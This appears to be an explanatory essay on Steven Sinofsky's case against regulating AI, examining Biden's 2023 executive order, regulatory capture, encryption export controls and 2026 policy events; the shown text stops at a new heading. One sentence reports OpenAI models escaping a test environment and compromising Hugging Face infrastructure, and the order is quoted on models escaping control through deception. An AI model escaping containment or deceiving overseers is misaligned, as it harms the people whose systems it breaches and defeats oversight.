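# Steven Sinofsky's Case Against AI Regulation

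## Who is Steven Sinofsky, and what does he say about regulating AI?

Steven Sinofsky (born 1965) is an American software executive and investor who ran Microsoft's Office and Windows businesses and now works part-time with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). Since May 2023 he has argued that AI is too young for governments to regulate, that existing law covers the ways people misuse it, and that early rules mostly help the large companies that can afford to follow them. He makes the case on X, on podcasts and in his newsletter, Hardcore Software.

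Sinofsky makes his case most fully in Hardcore Software's *211. Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, which he wrote in the week of President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 on "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI. He compares the AI of 2023 with the personal computer of 1990, which had no networking and hardly worked as intended. He argues that a law demanding bug-free software would have achieved nothing then, because engineers did not yet have the tools to fix faults reliably. He also gives the example of a doctor, who is liable under existing law for a bad diagnosis even if a computer helped make it, and he sees no reason why AI should change that.

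If AI is immature, regulators can't yet know which problems their rules will have to solve, so acting early brings little benefit. If courts and agencies can already punish misuse, waiting does little harm. And if early rules protect incumbents (companies that already hold a strong position in a market), acting early also does some damage. Anyone who accepts all three claims will want to wait. The argument probably depends most on the claim about existing law, because liability mostly works after somebody has suffered harm. It gives companies a reason to be careful and compensates victims, but it does much less about harm that no company could pay for and nobody could undo. People who worry about AI-assisted biological weapons or a loss of human control have that sort of harm in mind.

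Sinofsky supports some regulation. In the same essay he asks for stronger data privacy law, especially law that binds the government, and he tells people who think they have evidence of grave danger to take it to Congress. He also wrote that he was "by no means certain" AI would be the next big technology platform.

Nearly three years after his 2023 essay, Sinofsky still thought it was too soon to regulate AI. In *Steven Sinofsky: AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, a podcast episode that a16z released in July, Sinofsky, Jaffee and Puccini (2026) discuss governments that rush to regulate before they understand the technology. According to a16z's summary of the episode, existing laws "may already address many of the risks" people attribute to AI. This is a weaker claim than the one in his 2023 essay, where he wrote that existing regulation covers every use of AI.

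### Microsoft and the antitrust years

Sinofsky joined Microsoft in 1989 as a software engineer, and by 1994 he was technical assistant to Bill Gates, the company's co-founder and chief executive. That year a snowstorm stranded him at Cornell, his old university, where he noticed that students and staff were using the internet for everyday work. His memo about it, "Cornell Is Wired!", helped persuade Gates to take the web seriously. Sinofsky joined the new Office group later in 1994, became a vice president in charge of Office in 1998, and moved to Windows in early 2006. He became president of the Windows division in July 2009 and held the post through the releases of Windows 7, which sold very well, and Windows 8, which he has counted as a failure. Microsoft announced his departure in November 2012, and he left at the end of the year.

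Sinofsky was working inside the company with the most to lose when the internet, and later the smartphone, arrived. He tends to treat AI as another possible platform shift, a change in the base technology on which most software is built.

Microsoft was fighting the government for most of those years. The US Justice Department sued the company in July 1994, and Microsoft settled through a consent decree, a court-enforceable promise about its future conduct. In May 1998 the department and 20 state attorneys general sued again, accusing Microsoft of abusing its market power to hold back competitors, especially the browser company Netscape. In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft split into two companies, one for Windows and one for Office. An appeals court reversed the order a year later, and the parties settled in November 2001. When Sinofsky took his job in Windows, one of his first duties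 was complying with that settlement.

In *062. Split Up Microsoft*, a chapter of the memoir he published in the newsletter Hardcore Software, Sinofsky complains that people were demanding remedies for a problem nobody had defined. It was unclear whether they objected to what Microsoft did, how it did it, or how big it had become. He recalls that few people in government had any expertise in software. He also complains that the government moved too slowly. He and his colleagues thought its long case against IBM was solving a problem "long after it mattered", when the industry had already moved from mainframes to PCs. Both complaints carry over easily to AI, where he again sees officials proposing remedies before anyone can define the problem.

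Sinofsky also makes concessions in the chapter that are harder to reconcile with his case against AI regulation. He and his colleagues wished somebody could explain why technology was different from banks, telephones or oil, but found that it was not. Being new, he writes, "was not a free pass through the system". He even says that regulation "does work when it is eventually created through the system".

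One can reconcile this with his view of AI. The law used against Microsoft was the Sherman Act of 1890, a general statute that courts applied to particular conduct after years of evidence. He would like the law to treat AI in roughly the same way. But the process was slow, and by the time of the settlement Microsoft had "effectively crushed" Netscape, according to BusinessTech's *Former Microsoft exec joins Silicon Valley venture capital firm* (2013). Sinofsky takes the slowness of the courts as a reason to leave a fast-moving industry alone, but a regulator could as easily take it as a reason to set some rules before the damage is done.

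By Sinofsky's own account, the antitrust case hurt Microsoft less than one might expect. In *063. Managing the Antitrust Verdict*, the next chapter, he says the worst effects came from outside the office. Engineers had to defend the company at family dinners, and he had to talk the parents of job candidates through the case on the phone. Later, in Windows, he found a cultural problem, as the team pre-judged its choices by a legal process it did not understand well. TBPN Digest's *Steven Sinofsky on Microsoft's antitrust era, Apple's AI talent problem* (2025), which summarises an interview he gave that June, reports him saying that the legal process moved too slowly to disrupt daily work. Officials in Brussels, for example, would break for a 12-week summer recess during the work on a browser-choice screen that the European Union required. According to the same summary, Microsoft did itself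 more harm, because the pressure led it to put Windows at the centre of every product decision.

His testimony is useful, but it supports some of his claims better than others. He saw for himself that officials can misunderstand software and move slowly, but he did not see rules entrench an incumbent, because the incumbent in his case was Microsoft and the government was trying to reduce its power. For that claim he has to rely on reasoning and on other people's cases.

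### The interest question

Sinofsky announced on 22 August 2013 that he was joining a16z as a "board partner" (some biographies give 2012, the year he left Microsoft). CRN's *Former Windows Chief Sinofsky Joins VC Firm Andreessen Horowitz* quotes him as saying that he would represent the firm on the boards of companies it owns stakes in when opportunities came up, but would "not be a full-time member of the firm". He also planned to continue teaching at Harvard, according to VentureBeat's *Former Windows guru Steven Sinofsky joins Andreessen Horowitz as board partner*. a16z's staff page, *Steven Sinofsky*, still lists him as a board partner in 2026. He has also invested his own money in startups.

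The firm has a large stake in AI law. Johnston (2026), in *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, reports that a16z helped launch a $100 million super PAC, a fund that may spend without limit on US elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. The firm also pushed successfully for an executive order aimed at undermining state AI laws. Johnston wrote the article for the Midas Project, which campaigns against the firm's conduct, and the article's 18 case studies are a selection of the investments Johnston considers most notorious. One is Doublespeed, which received $1 million from a16z in October 2025 and runs thousands of social media accounts that advertise products by passing off AI-generated people as real.

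Johnston complains that the methods of companies like Doublespeed can do harm even where they do not plainly break the law. If that is right, existing law leaves gaps, though American rules on deceptive advertising may well cover some of what Doublespeed does.

Sinofsky is not a spokesman for a16z. The podcast page carries a notice that the views are those of the individual and not of the firm, and a16z does its own lobbying, including its campaign against the California AI safety bill SB 1047. But he works for a16z, and lighter rules would probably raise the value of the companies it has backed. Someone in his position might well say that AI needs no new rules whether or not it was true. His belief is therefore weak evidence for the claim, despite his experience as an executive, and a reader has reason to wonder which examples he has left out.

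The discount should be larger where Sinofsky asks to be taken on trust than where other people can check his arguments. Anyone can look up whether discrimination by means of software is already illegal. But he also suggests that large AI companies supplied the technical limits in Biden's order to suit their own plans, while admitting that he has "no idea" where the numbers came from and that his explanation is a guess.

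Sinofsky could hardly object to scrutiny of his own interests, since he looks at who would profit when a big AI company asks for regulation. It is fair to ask who would profit, whether the argument comes from Google, OpenAI or a16z, but the answer doesn't show that the argument is wrong. His doubts about regulating technology go back to the 1990s, long before he joined a16z, which may count slightly in his favour, though they also suited his employer at the time.

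### Precaution, capture and open models

Sinofsky's first piece on regulating AI, *205. Regulating AI: Is being proactive now the right first step?* (Sinofsky, 2023), appeared on 15 May 2023, less than six months after the release of ChatGPT. It is about the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology should be restricted until it is shown to be safe, even where harm is uncertain. He notes that people have written about the risks of computers more "intelligent" than humans for decades, and asks whether the alarm of 2023 is about a new risk or is "simply a desire to finally declare those worries real". He grants that nobody wants to dismiss real risks, then discusses the problems with extreme precaution.

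The principle shifts the burden of proof. An American software company can normally sell a product until somebody shows that it breaks the law or does harm, while a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Regulating AI like medicine would put the burden on the developer, which is why Sinofsky, in his 2023 Hardcore Software essay, describes the safety section of Biden's order as treating AI as "guilty until proven innocent".

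Precaution is harder to apply to AI than to drugs. A trial can test a drug's few approved uses, but a general-purpose AI model has more uses than anyone can list, so nobody could prove it safe in all of them. Delay also harms the people the technology would have helped. Supporters of precaution reply that a government can lift an unnecessary restriction later, even if some of the lost years will not come back, but cannot reverse a catastrophe. Much of the disagreement between Sinofsky and his opponents is about whether AI could cause irreversible harm of this kind, and how soon.

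His opening question does not settle this. People can worry for decades too early about something that later becomes dangerous, so a long record of false alarms is a reason to doubt the people raising them but only weak evidence about the current technology. Precautions also vary in strictness. Requiring a company to report safety tests is a much smaller burden than banning a release, so an argument that rules out the ban may not rule out the reporting requirement.

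Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, usually through its largest firms, shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large firms have lobbyists and the experts whom officials want to consult. Compliance is also cheaper for them relative to their size. If following a rule takes five full-time lawyers, that adds little to the staff of a company of 100,000 people but increases the staff of a ten-person startup by half. This advantage can exist without any lobbying. Sinofsky combines the two claims when he says that Biden's order was either a product of capture or at least "enormously beneficial to incumbents", but they need different evidence. Showing capture requires knowing who influenced the text and how, while showing that a rule favours incumbents requires knowing only what it costs and who has to pay. An exemption for small companies would address the complaint about cost but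 not the one about influence.

Open-weight models are part of Sinofsky's argument because they offer newcomers a way around the incumbents. Training an AI model produces a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that determine how it responds. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish them, so that anyone can download the model, run it and modify it. Sinofsky usually calls this "open source", although strictly speaking that term requires more than the weights, such as the code and information about the training data. Very few people, even in AI, know exactly how "open source" and "open weight" differ, according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

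A startup can build on an open-weight model without a larger rival's permission. But after release, the model's developer cannot recall the model or monitor how people use their copies. A law that holds developers responsible for later misuse therefore puts the greatest burden on those who publish their weights. Supporters of such a law worry about the same loss of control.

### His main texts on AI rules

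Sinofsky's newsletter archive has eight pieces from May 2025 to March 2026, none of them about AI rules. He then wrote about such rules in all four pieces from July to September 2026, if one counts a law school's classroom policy.

- 15 May 2023: *Regulating AI: Is being proactive now the right first step?*, on the precautionary principle.
- Week of 30 October 2023: *Regulating AI by Executive Order is the Real AI Risk*, against Biden's order.
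- 31 January 2025: Sinofsky (2025), an essay on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and why core technologies become cheap commodities, which the online magazine Pirate Wires republished from his newsletter.
- 11 July 2026: *Banning AI in Law School: We've Seen This Before*, on the University of Chicago's new teaching policy.
- 23 July 2026: *Distillation Is Not Anti-American, Weaponizing It Is*, against government intervention in distillation, the training of one model on another's output.
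- 27 July 2026: *AI Doesn't Need New Rules Yet*, the a16z podcast episode.
- 30 August 2026: *Armageddon by Anthropomorphism*, on AI as a change in the speed and scale of computer security but not in its nature.
- 29 September 2026: *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, on the US government's record of controlling technology and abusing it, with encryption as an example.

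## Why did he call the 2023 executive order the real AI risk?

President Biden's order of 30 October 2023 was 36 pages long and mostly directed federal agencies to write guidelines, study risks, hire specialists and enforce existing law. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, classifies it as applying mainly to the government rather than the private sector. AI companies were worried about section 4.2, which required developers of the largest models to report to the government on their training runs, their security and their safety tests.

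Sinofsky thought the executive order was more dangerous than AI itself. He expected it to stifle invention and hand the next computing platform to incumbents or, "far more likely", to new companies in other countries. The order's text supports some of his reasons better than others.

### An order instead of a law

A president can't create new powers by executive order, so officials drafting one have to search existing statutes for powers to use. Sinofsky thinks this leads them to regulate what they can instead of what they should. His best example is a part of the order he likes, which eases immigration for AI specialists. He wants more immigrants in technology generally, but Biden could only ease the rules for one kind of worker, and large companies would write job descriptions to qualify. Sinofsky also complains that an executive order leaves no record of debate, that opponents can challenge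 only the president's authority to issue it, and that the next president can cancel it. He compares this to building a product under constant threat of a reorganisation.

Section 4.2 fits his description well. Biden based it on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, argued that the law is meant to boost production and secure physical goods, and that Biden stretched it to make companies disclose information. Ng (2023), the AI researcher who co-founded Google Brain, wrote the day after the order that using this law "distorts AI through the lens of security". Nick Heer agrees in Pixel Envy's *Managing 'A.I.' Risks* that an executive order is the wrong way to make such rules, but he rejects Sinofsky's conclusion and doesn't think a bad procedure is a reason to give up on regulating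 AI.

Sinofsky overstates how closed the process was. He writes that competing interests had no way to weigh in, but *White House Moves to Regulate AI*, an article from Ng's education company DeepLearning.AI, reports six months of consultation with the AI community and others. Such consultation is weaker than a public hearing because officials choose whom to consult.

He also treats Congress's inaction on AI as a sign that legislators saw no urgency. This is weak evidence, because Congress often fails to act on important issues. It had not passed a general privacy law either, though Sinofsky says in the same essay that the country badly needs one.

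### Would the definition have covered a spreadsheet?

Biden took his definition of AI from a 2020 statute. It covers any machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". Sinofsky points out that this would include a spreadsheet on a 1981 PC that fetched stock prices through a modem and recommended buying or selling. He adds that Congress wrote the definition for a law that funded AI research, where a broad definition does little harm, and that a rule meant to restrain AI needs a narrower one.

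He is mostly right, but the definition's second sentence also requires an AI system to perceive its environment, turn what it perceives into a model "in an automated manner", and use the model to come up with options. A spreadsheet whose owner typed in the formulas arguably fails this test, because a person did the modelling. In Pixel Envy's *On Steven Sinofsky's Post on Regulating A.I.*, Heer similarly complains that people apply the term "AI" to chatbots, facial recognition and self-driving cars alike.

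The reporting duty, however, had its own, much narrower definition, which would not include a spreadsheet. It applied to a "dual-use foundation model", which had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, a wide range of uses, and high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception.

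Sinofsky replies that "everything that exists already fits", since weaker models and the internet offer help with such weapons too. But to fit, a model had to be large and lower the barrier to such weapons "substantially". The order's broad definition of AI mattered more for its instructions on discrimination and consumer protection, where an eager agency might have stretched it to cover ordinary software.

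### What the thresholds did

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications, and the total roughly measures how much computing the training used. The order set three computing thresholds.

| Threshold | What it applied to | What the company had to report |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 operations | Training any model | Training plans, security measures, who holds the weights, and results of tests in which people attack the model to find flaws |
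| 10^23 operations | Training mainly on biological sequence data | The same |
| 10^20 operations per second | A computing cluster in one data centre with very fast internal links | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power |

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. Real training runs take longer because the chips never work at full speed.

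Sinofsky sees these numbers as limits on invention. He imagines regulators capping early spreadsheets at 255 rows because the largest ones at the time had 255, without realising that the number reflected the limits of a processor that would be out of date in five years.

The comparison fails because the order didn't cap anything. Sinofsky quotes the two clauses that contain the numbers but omits the sentence that introduces them. In the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), that sentence makes the numbers a trigger for "reporting requirements", so a company could train a model that exceeded them tenfold if it told the government. Biden's numbers applied only until the Secretary of Commerce set the technical conditions, which the secretary then had to update "as needed on a regular basis".

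Others read the order this way at the time. Axios' *AI+* (2023) reported that it contained no licensing requirement, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #25* noted that companies would not have to adopt adequate safety practices. Sinofsky recommends Zvi Mowshowitz's *On the Executive Order* for a section-by-section view. Mowshowitz calls the thresholds "highly reasonable" and says that, for the time being, companies could do as they liked if they reported it to the government.

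In Stratechery's *Attenuating Innovation (AI)*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson fully endorsed Sinofsky's conclusion and made a similar mistake. He wrote that companies could exceed the order's limits if they were "registered and approved", but the order had no approval step.

In a fairer version of Sinofsky's spreadsheet story, the maker of a 256-row spreadsheet would have to notify the Commerce Department. That would still be silly, and part of his objection holds. The amount of computing is a crude measure of danger, and any threshold based on it soon becomes outdated. According to an early legal commentary on JD Supra, computing power per dollar grows about tenfold every few years, which could soon have put the cluster threshold within reach of many firms. Regular updates would have solved this only if officials made them in time. Sinofsky also warns that engineers will design around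 any fixed limit, but they have much less reason to avoid a reporting requirement than a ban.

DeepLearning.AI's article raises an objection that applies even to a rule that only requires reporting. It found "much good" in the order but called foundation models "the wrong focus", because reporting and standards slow basic technology. It preferred rules for risky applications, such as medical devices and loan underwriting. How much this matters depends on how much the requirements slow development, and a report is probably a small expense for a company that can pay for 10^26 operations. A regulator of medical devices would also have no reason to look at a model that might help somebody build a weapon.

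The technology writer Ian Betteridge, whom Heer quotes, thinks the industry should get used to "a little stifling". Nobody is allowed to run an experimental reactor in the middle of a city or do experimental chemistry in a garage, and he finds those restrictions entirely justified. Sinofsky could answer that people already know how reactors and chemicals cause harm. But a reactor needs a permit, while section 4.2 of Biden's order only required AI developers to submit a report, so someone could reject Betteridge's comparison and still think the section was reasonable.

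### Who gained from the order?

Sinofsky counts 29 officials of roughly cabinet rank with a role in the order and argues that only the largest companies could deal with 29 departments. His count is right. Biden set up a White House AI Council with a chair and 28 named members, including the Secretary of Agriculture and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. But the council's job was to coordinate the agencies, and no company had to deal with all its members. Only the Commerce Department was in charge of the reporting duty.

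His case is stronger on what might have come next. The law firm Latham & Watkins, in *President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), told clients that the order called for studies and future regulations across much of the federal government. A startup selling AI to hospitals and banks could have had to answer to several regulators, and Sinofsky notes that few new companies can meet the existing security and health-privacy standards for selling software. The lower threshold for biological data might also have covered some small biotechnology firms.

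The main duty would have fallen on those who could afford the largest training runs. Two weeks after the order, probably no AI system had met the 10^26 threshold, according to CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University.

Sinofsky offers very little evidence about who influenced the order's text. He asserts that incumbents provided input through lobbyists and White House contacts, but he names no meeting or document. He also guesses that large AI companies supplied the thresholds to suit their own plans. That fits the order badly, because those companies' next models would probably have been the first to cross the thresholds.

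Other sources offer better evidence of influence. DeepLearning.AI's article reports that the White House met the chief executives of Alphabet, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May 2023 and reached voluntary agreements with seven AI companies in July. Platformer's *Biden seeks to rein in AI* described the order as giving AI companies "the guardrails they asked for". So the companies had access and got a result they liked, which is consistent with either regulatory capture or an ordinary consultation that ended in mild rules.

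Thompson argues from the motives of the people who signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He counted 30 signers from OpenAI, 15 from Anthropic, 81 from Google and seven from Microsoft. He found none from Apple or Amazon, and only two from Meta, both junior employees. In what he calls an "ultra-cynical" analysis, he concludes that the early winners in AI were the most invested in raising alarm. But the numbers would look much the same if the people who build the most advanced models were the most worried about them. The theory is also a bit too flexible, since it explains OpenAI's signatures by the company being ahead and Google's by the company being slow to release products.

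Casey Newton answered Sinofsky and other critics that week in Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*, arguing that some safety rules are not regulatory capture and that even challengers to the big companies were asking the government to intervene. Heer's reply is more interesting, because he accepts that early rules slow a young industry. He thinks waiting is worse, because once the industry matures, its companies can afford to write the laws. He also doubts that the industry is young in the relevant sense, since many of the businesses building AI are among the most valuable in the world. Sinofsky's argument depends on there being a later time when officials understand AI well enough to regulate it and the companies are not yet too powerful to regulate, but he gives no reason to expect one.

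### Doctors, lenders and developers

Sinofsky argues that existing law already covers other uses of AI besides a doctor's. Architects and inspectors stay liable for their work whatever tools they use, and discrimination is illegal with or without AI. He thinks special rules for AI would do harm, because they would give professions an excuse to avoid it, insurers a reason to raise their rates and lawyers new grounds to sue.

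Biden agreed with much of this. Under section 2 of the order, using AI "does not excuse organizations from their legal obligations", and the government would enforce existing consumer protection laws. Sinofsky concedes that the later sections are largely routine government work.

The remaining dispute is about whether existing laws are enough. Heer argues that hiring and housing still need rules on how people may use AI, even with a ban on bias. I find this plausible for lending, since a rejected applicant may never learn that software scored the application.

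Heer also disputes Sinofsky's statement that there were "no in-market products" to cause problems, pointing to companies that were already selling access to biased models. Just before making that statement, Sinofsky himself had mentioned AI products "in market less than a year."

The doctor example is less relevant to section 4.2, which applied to developers before anyone uses their models. Malpractice law doesn't require an AI company to tell the government that its model can help with a biological weapon, or how well the company guards the model's weights.

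*Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department used export-control law to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a cybersecurity risk. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Nolan that the government was right to act but "only had one regulatory tool it could use". Existing law arguably worked, since the models came off the market, but legal experts doubted that the move would have survived a court challenge, because export controls were not designed for AI models that people use over the internet.

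The next month, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. LawAI cites assessments that US state laws may be ill-equipped to handle such events.

In a podcast that came out at the end of that July, Sinofsky and colleagues discuss why AI does not yet need new rules. Smith came to nearly the opposite view. *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026) describes a BBC interview in which he said that a washing machine is subject to more safety rules than AI and that voluntary pledges are no longer enough. He wants an emergency brake on AI that controls critical infrastructure, a legal duty to tell victims when an AI agent breaks into their systems, and government evaluators to sign off on frontier models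 before release.

Sinofsky's theory of capture predicts that Microsoft would say something like this. Microsoft can absorb the delay of a government review more easily than a startup can, and it sells the cloud services in which Smith would install some of the brakes. Capture is a weaker explanation for the duty to report incidents, which would expose large companies' accidents and barely burden a startup that has none. That duty also meets Sinofsky's standard of regulating known problems. His objections are stronger against requiring sign-off before release, because inspectors know what bad milk is, while experts agree much less about how to show that a frontier model is safe.

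### After the revocation

Biden's order had lasted less than fifteen months when President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term (Counsel Stack, *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*). In a further order (Federal Register, 2025), Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Sinofsky had warned of such a revocation, recalling that Trump and Biden had each cancelled a batch of their predecessor's orders on their first day in office.

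The revocation left his larger predictions untested. The order didn't last long enough, or require enough of most companies, for anyone to attribute the industry's later development to it. American AI has succeeded since 2025 and the large AI companies are strong, but neither fact shows whether he was right that the order would have stifled invention and entrenched those companies. Nobody can know whether officials would have kept the thresholds up to date, or turned the many reports Biden had asked for into restrictions on private companies.

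Trump later issued his own AI order, which Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes as a voluntary framework for evaluating frontier models and giving the government early access to them. Ng (2026), in *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, called this order "a close call" but "a reasonable compromise". He still thought that no regulation is often better than too much, but he now saw "a legitimate risk" because Anthropic's Mythos had become so good at finding flaws in software.

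The voluntary framework did not stop the Commerce Department from using export controls on Anthropic that same month. In Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, calls the outcome "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Sinofsky's complaint about rule by executive order applies more strongly to this regime than to Biden's order, which at least had published thresholds and duties. But Transformer blames the improvisation on legislators who failed to act in time. That is a problem for anyone who wants to wait to legislate, because if an emergency comes before Congress has passed a law, a president will use whatever powers are available.

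## Do history and the state of the technology support waiting?

Sinofsky rests much of his case for waiting on the history of computing. In his 2023 essay he imagines the early days of the microprocessor, the database and the internet, and asks what would have happened if the government had treated them as Biden's order treated AI. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People feared earlier computing technologies much as they now fear AI.
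2. The government held back and regulated only the problems it knew about.
3. The technologies brought enormous benefits, and people dealt with the harms as they came up.
4. AI resembles those technologies in the ways that matter.
5. So the government should hold back on AI too.

Sinofsky writes mostly about the old fears and the later benefits, which few people would dispute. He says much less about whether AI resembles a database, and he is only partly right that the government held back from regulating.

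### Did the government hold back?

Several of Sinofsky's examples are rules that nobody passed. He imagines officials in the 1970s worrying that electronic calculators would put "math people" out of work or help an enemy, and so limiting how fast a microprocessor could run or how large a number it could compute. In his database example, only IBM may build large databases, and everyone else must stay under a size limit or follow expensive rules that IBM helped write. He insists that "these are not fantasies", because many people wanted such limits, but he cites books, films and university debates rather than any proposed rule.

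Congress did regulate databases in the 1970s. The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans the right to dispute errors in their credit files and limited who could see them. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricted what federal agencies could do with personal records, and Congress justified it partly by finding that computers had "greatly magnified the harm to individual privacy" that record-keeping could cause. Both laws came before 1979, when Oracle began selling a relational database, the kind most businesses came to use.

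Sinofsky could fairly answer that neither law limited the size of a database or decided who could build one. Congress regulated what people did with the data, which is close to what he recommends for AI. But it acted while the technology was young, and the database industry did very well afterwards. The example supports early, narrow rules about as well as it supports waiting.

The government also paid for much of the technology. In *Who Paid for Computing Technology?*, Krzyzanowski (2026) points out that people usually credit private industry for technologies that began with federal money, including the network the Defense Department funded. Sinofsky acknowledges that the government created agencies to invent things, and paying for research is very different from restricting it. But it is hard to tell how much of the later success came from the absence of rules and how much from the money.

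### Encryption

Encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, is a better example for Sinofsky because the government did restrict it. According to Technology's Stories' *Regulating Contested Reality*, the National Security Agency, and later the FBI, tried to control the spread of encryption research once American businesses and academics took it up in the 1970s. By the 1990s, officials classified strong encryption as a munition. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* recounts that they investigated the programmer Phil Zimmermann over the spread of his email encryption software and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have let the government read encrypted messages.

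Exporters could generally use keys of only 40 bits. That allows about a trillion keys, few enough for computers to try them all. Sinofsky treats such limits as a precedent for the computing thresholds in Biden's order. The limits also stunted the growth of US software companies abroad, according to Pessimists Archive's *Joe Biden Kicked Off the Encryption Wars*, and Bill Gates was among those who lobbied against them. The Clinton administration moved most commercial encryption to looser controls in 1996 and relaxed the rules again in 1999.

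In *Government(s) Controlling AI Sounds Safer, But…*, his essay of 29 September 2026, Sinofsky presents encryption as part of a pattern in which the US government both controls a technology and abuses it. Officials did defend a bad rule for years on national security grounds. But the history doesn't fit the claim that computing flourished because the government held back, since the government interfered with encryption for decades and online commerce grew anyway. Sinofsky also exaggerates when he writes that the government temporarily banned encryption. The main restrictions were on exports, and Americans could use strong encryption at home.

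The comparison with AI became much more direct in June 2026, when the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department's letter required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could access the Mythos and Fable models. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks, according to Lee, Ramsden and Loring's *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (2026). The EFF, a digital-rights group that challenged the encryption controls in the 1990s, says that limits on access to AI models threaten free speech in the same way. Sinofsky had made a similar argument in 2023, recalling a T-shirt printed with encryption code that the government treated as a munition.

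A frontier model's weights take up an enormous amount of storage and usually sit on the developer's own servers, so the government can restrict access to them in a way it never could with published mathematics. Such a restriction works only until somebody releases an open-weight model that is about as good.

Encryption also mostly protects the people who use it, while a model that finds software flaws is as useful to attackers as to defenders. According to Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), the two uses can't be separated, just as doctors can't learn to treat poisonings without learning about poisons. The same article predicts that a scheme for making models report malicious requests would work for "a few months at best", because it would not cover open models that people run themselves. That supports Sinofsky's doubts about whether controls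 can work, but it also makes AI look rather more dangerous than encryption.

### Jobs and law schools

Sinofsky recalls that people expected the PC to put typists, bookkeepers and accountants out of work. Instead, he writes, word processors and spreadsheets led many more people to do that sort of work, with better skills. He cites supermarket self-checkout as a reason to doubt that AI will simply replace workers in the near term. In February 2026 he applied the same thinking to programmers, arguing that AI changes who builds software but not how much of it the world needs.

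He may be right about total employment, but it can rise while typists lose their jobs, and he admits that disruption is "enormously difficult on specific individuals". The precedent also depends on people moving to tasks the machine can't do, and a sufficiently general AI might do those tasks too. In any case, jobs are a weak reason to oppose safety rules, because whether a company reports its safety tests to the government doesn't affect whether bookkeepers keep their jobs.

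His most detailed example comes from education. In *Banning AI in Law School* (2026), Sinofsky compares the University of Chicago's new policy with an episode at Harvard Law School around 1982, when a portable computer weighed 25 pounds. Two students brought computers to Alan Dershowitz's criminal law exam, and others worried that this was unfair. After some months, Harvard banned computers and word processors from exams. Within a few years, law students used computers everywhere.

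Sinofsky had a similar experience at Cornell in 1983, when his writing class took part in an experiment on whether word processors improved students' work. The organisers supplied two machines and expected students to draft on paper, then book a machine to type up the result. But the students wanted to write at the machines, so they could never get enough time on them. This is good evidence for his claim that people in charge of a new tool often don't foresee how it will change the work.

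Sinofsky goes further and calls preemptive regulation "the enemy of progress". Harvard's ban doesn't show that, because it only inconvenienced a few students and computers spread anyway. If early restrictions are as futile as he says, they probably can't do much damage either. A school rule is also a weak analogy for a law, because students can choose another school and a dean can change the rule the following year.

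Chicago's policy is narrower than the word "banning" suggests. It keeps phones, tablets and laptops out of core first-year classrooms, according to TaxProf Blog's *Law Schools Tell Students to Put AI Away* (2026). A reader objected in the Hardcore Software comments that Sinofsky gave the school too little credit for encouraging AI in clinics and other practical settings. Another comment compared using AI in education to lifting weights at the gym with a forklift.

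Chris Hoofnagle, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Sinofsky's favourite example, the calculator, against him. In an interview reproduced in TaxProf Blog's *UC-Berkeley Law School Cracks Down on AI* (2026), he says that "you wouldn't give a second grader a calculator", because children have to learn the basics first. Someone who thinks calculators were a great invention can still agree with Hoofnagle.

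### Choosing the winners

Sinofsky chose the microprocessor, the spreadsheet and the internet knowing that they had all turned out well. A fair test would start with technologies that people feared at the time, regardless of how they turned out. It would include leaded petrol, which the US government let companies sell despite warnings from public-health scientists in the 1920s, and which poisoned people for decades. It would also include thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects in Europe. An American regulator held up its approval, which spared most American families.

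The bias can also run the other way, because people can see the harm from a product that reached the market but not the inventions that a rule prevented. Sinofsky's example is nuclear power. He blames the government for the United States having plenty of warheads but few power plants. He also thinks official hostility to facial recognition has held back harmless uses in homes and shops.

Sinofsky's opponents deny that AI is mainly another kind of computer product. He would be assuming that it is if he replied that petrol and drugs don't belong on the list because they have nothing to do with computing.

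Some of his evidence comes from fiction. He cites the *Star Trek* episode "The Ultimate Computer" as a triumph of man over machine, but the computer kills everyone aboard another starship before the captain persuades it to shut itself down.

### Is AI still like the PC of 1990?

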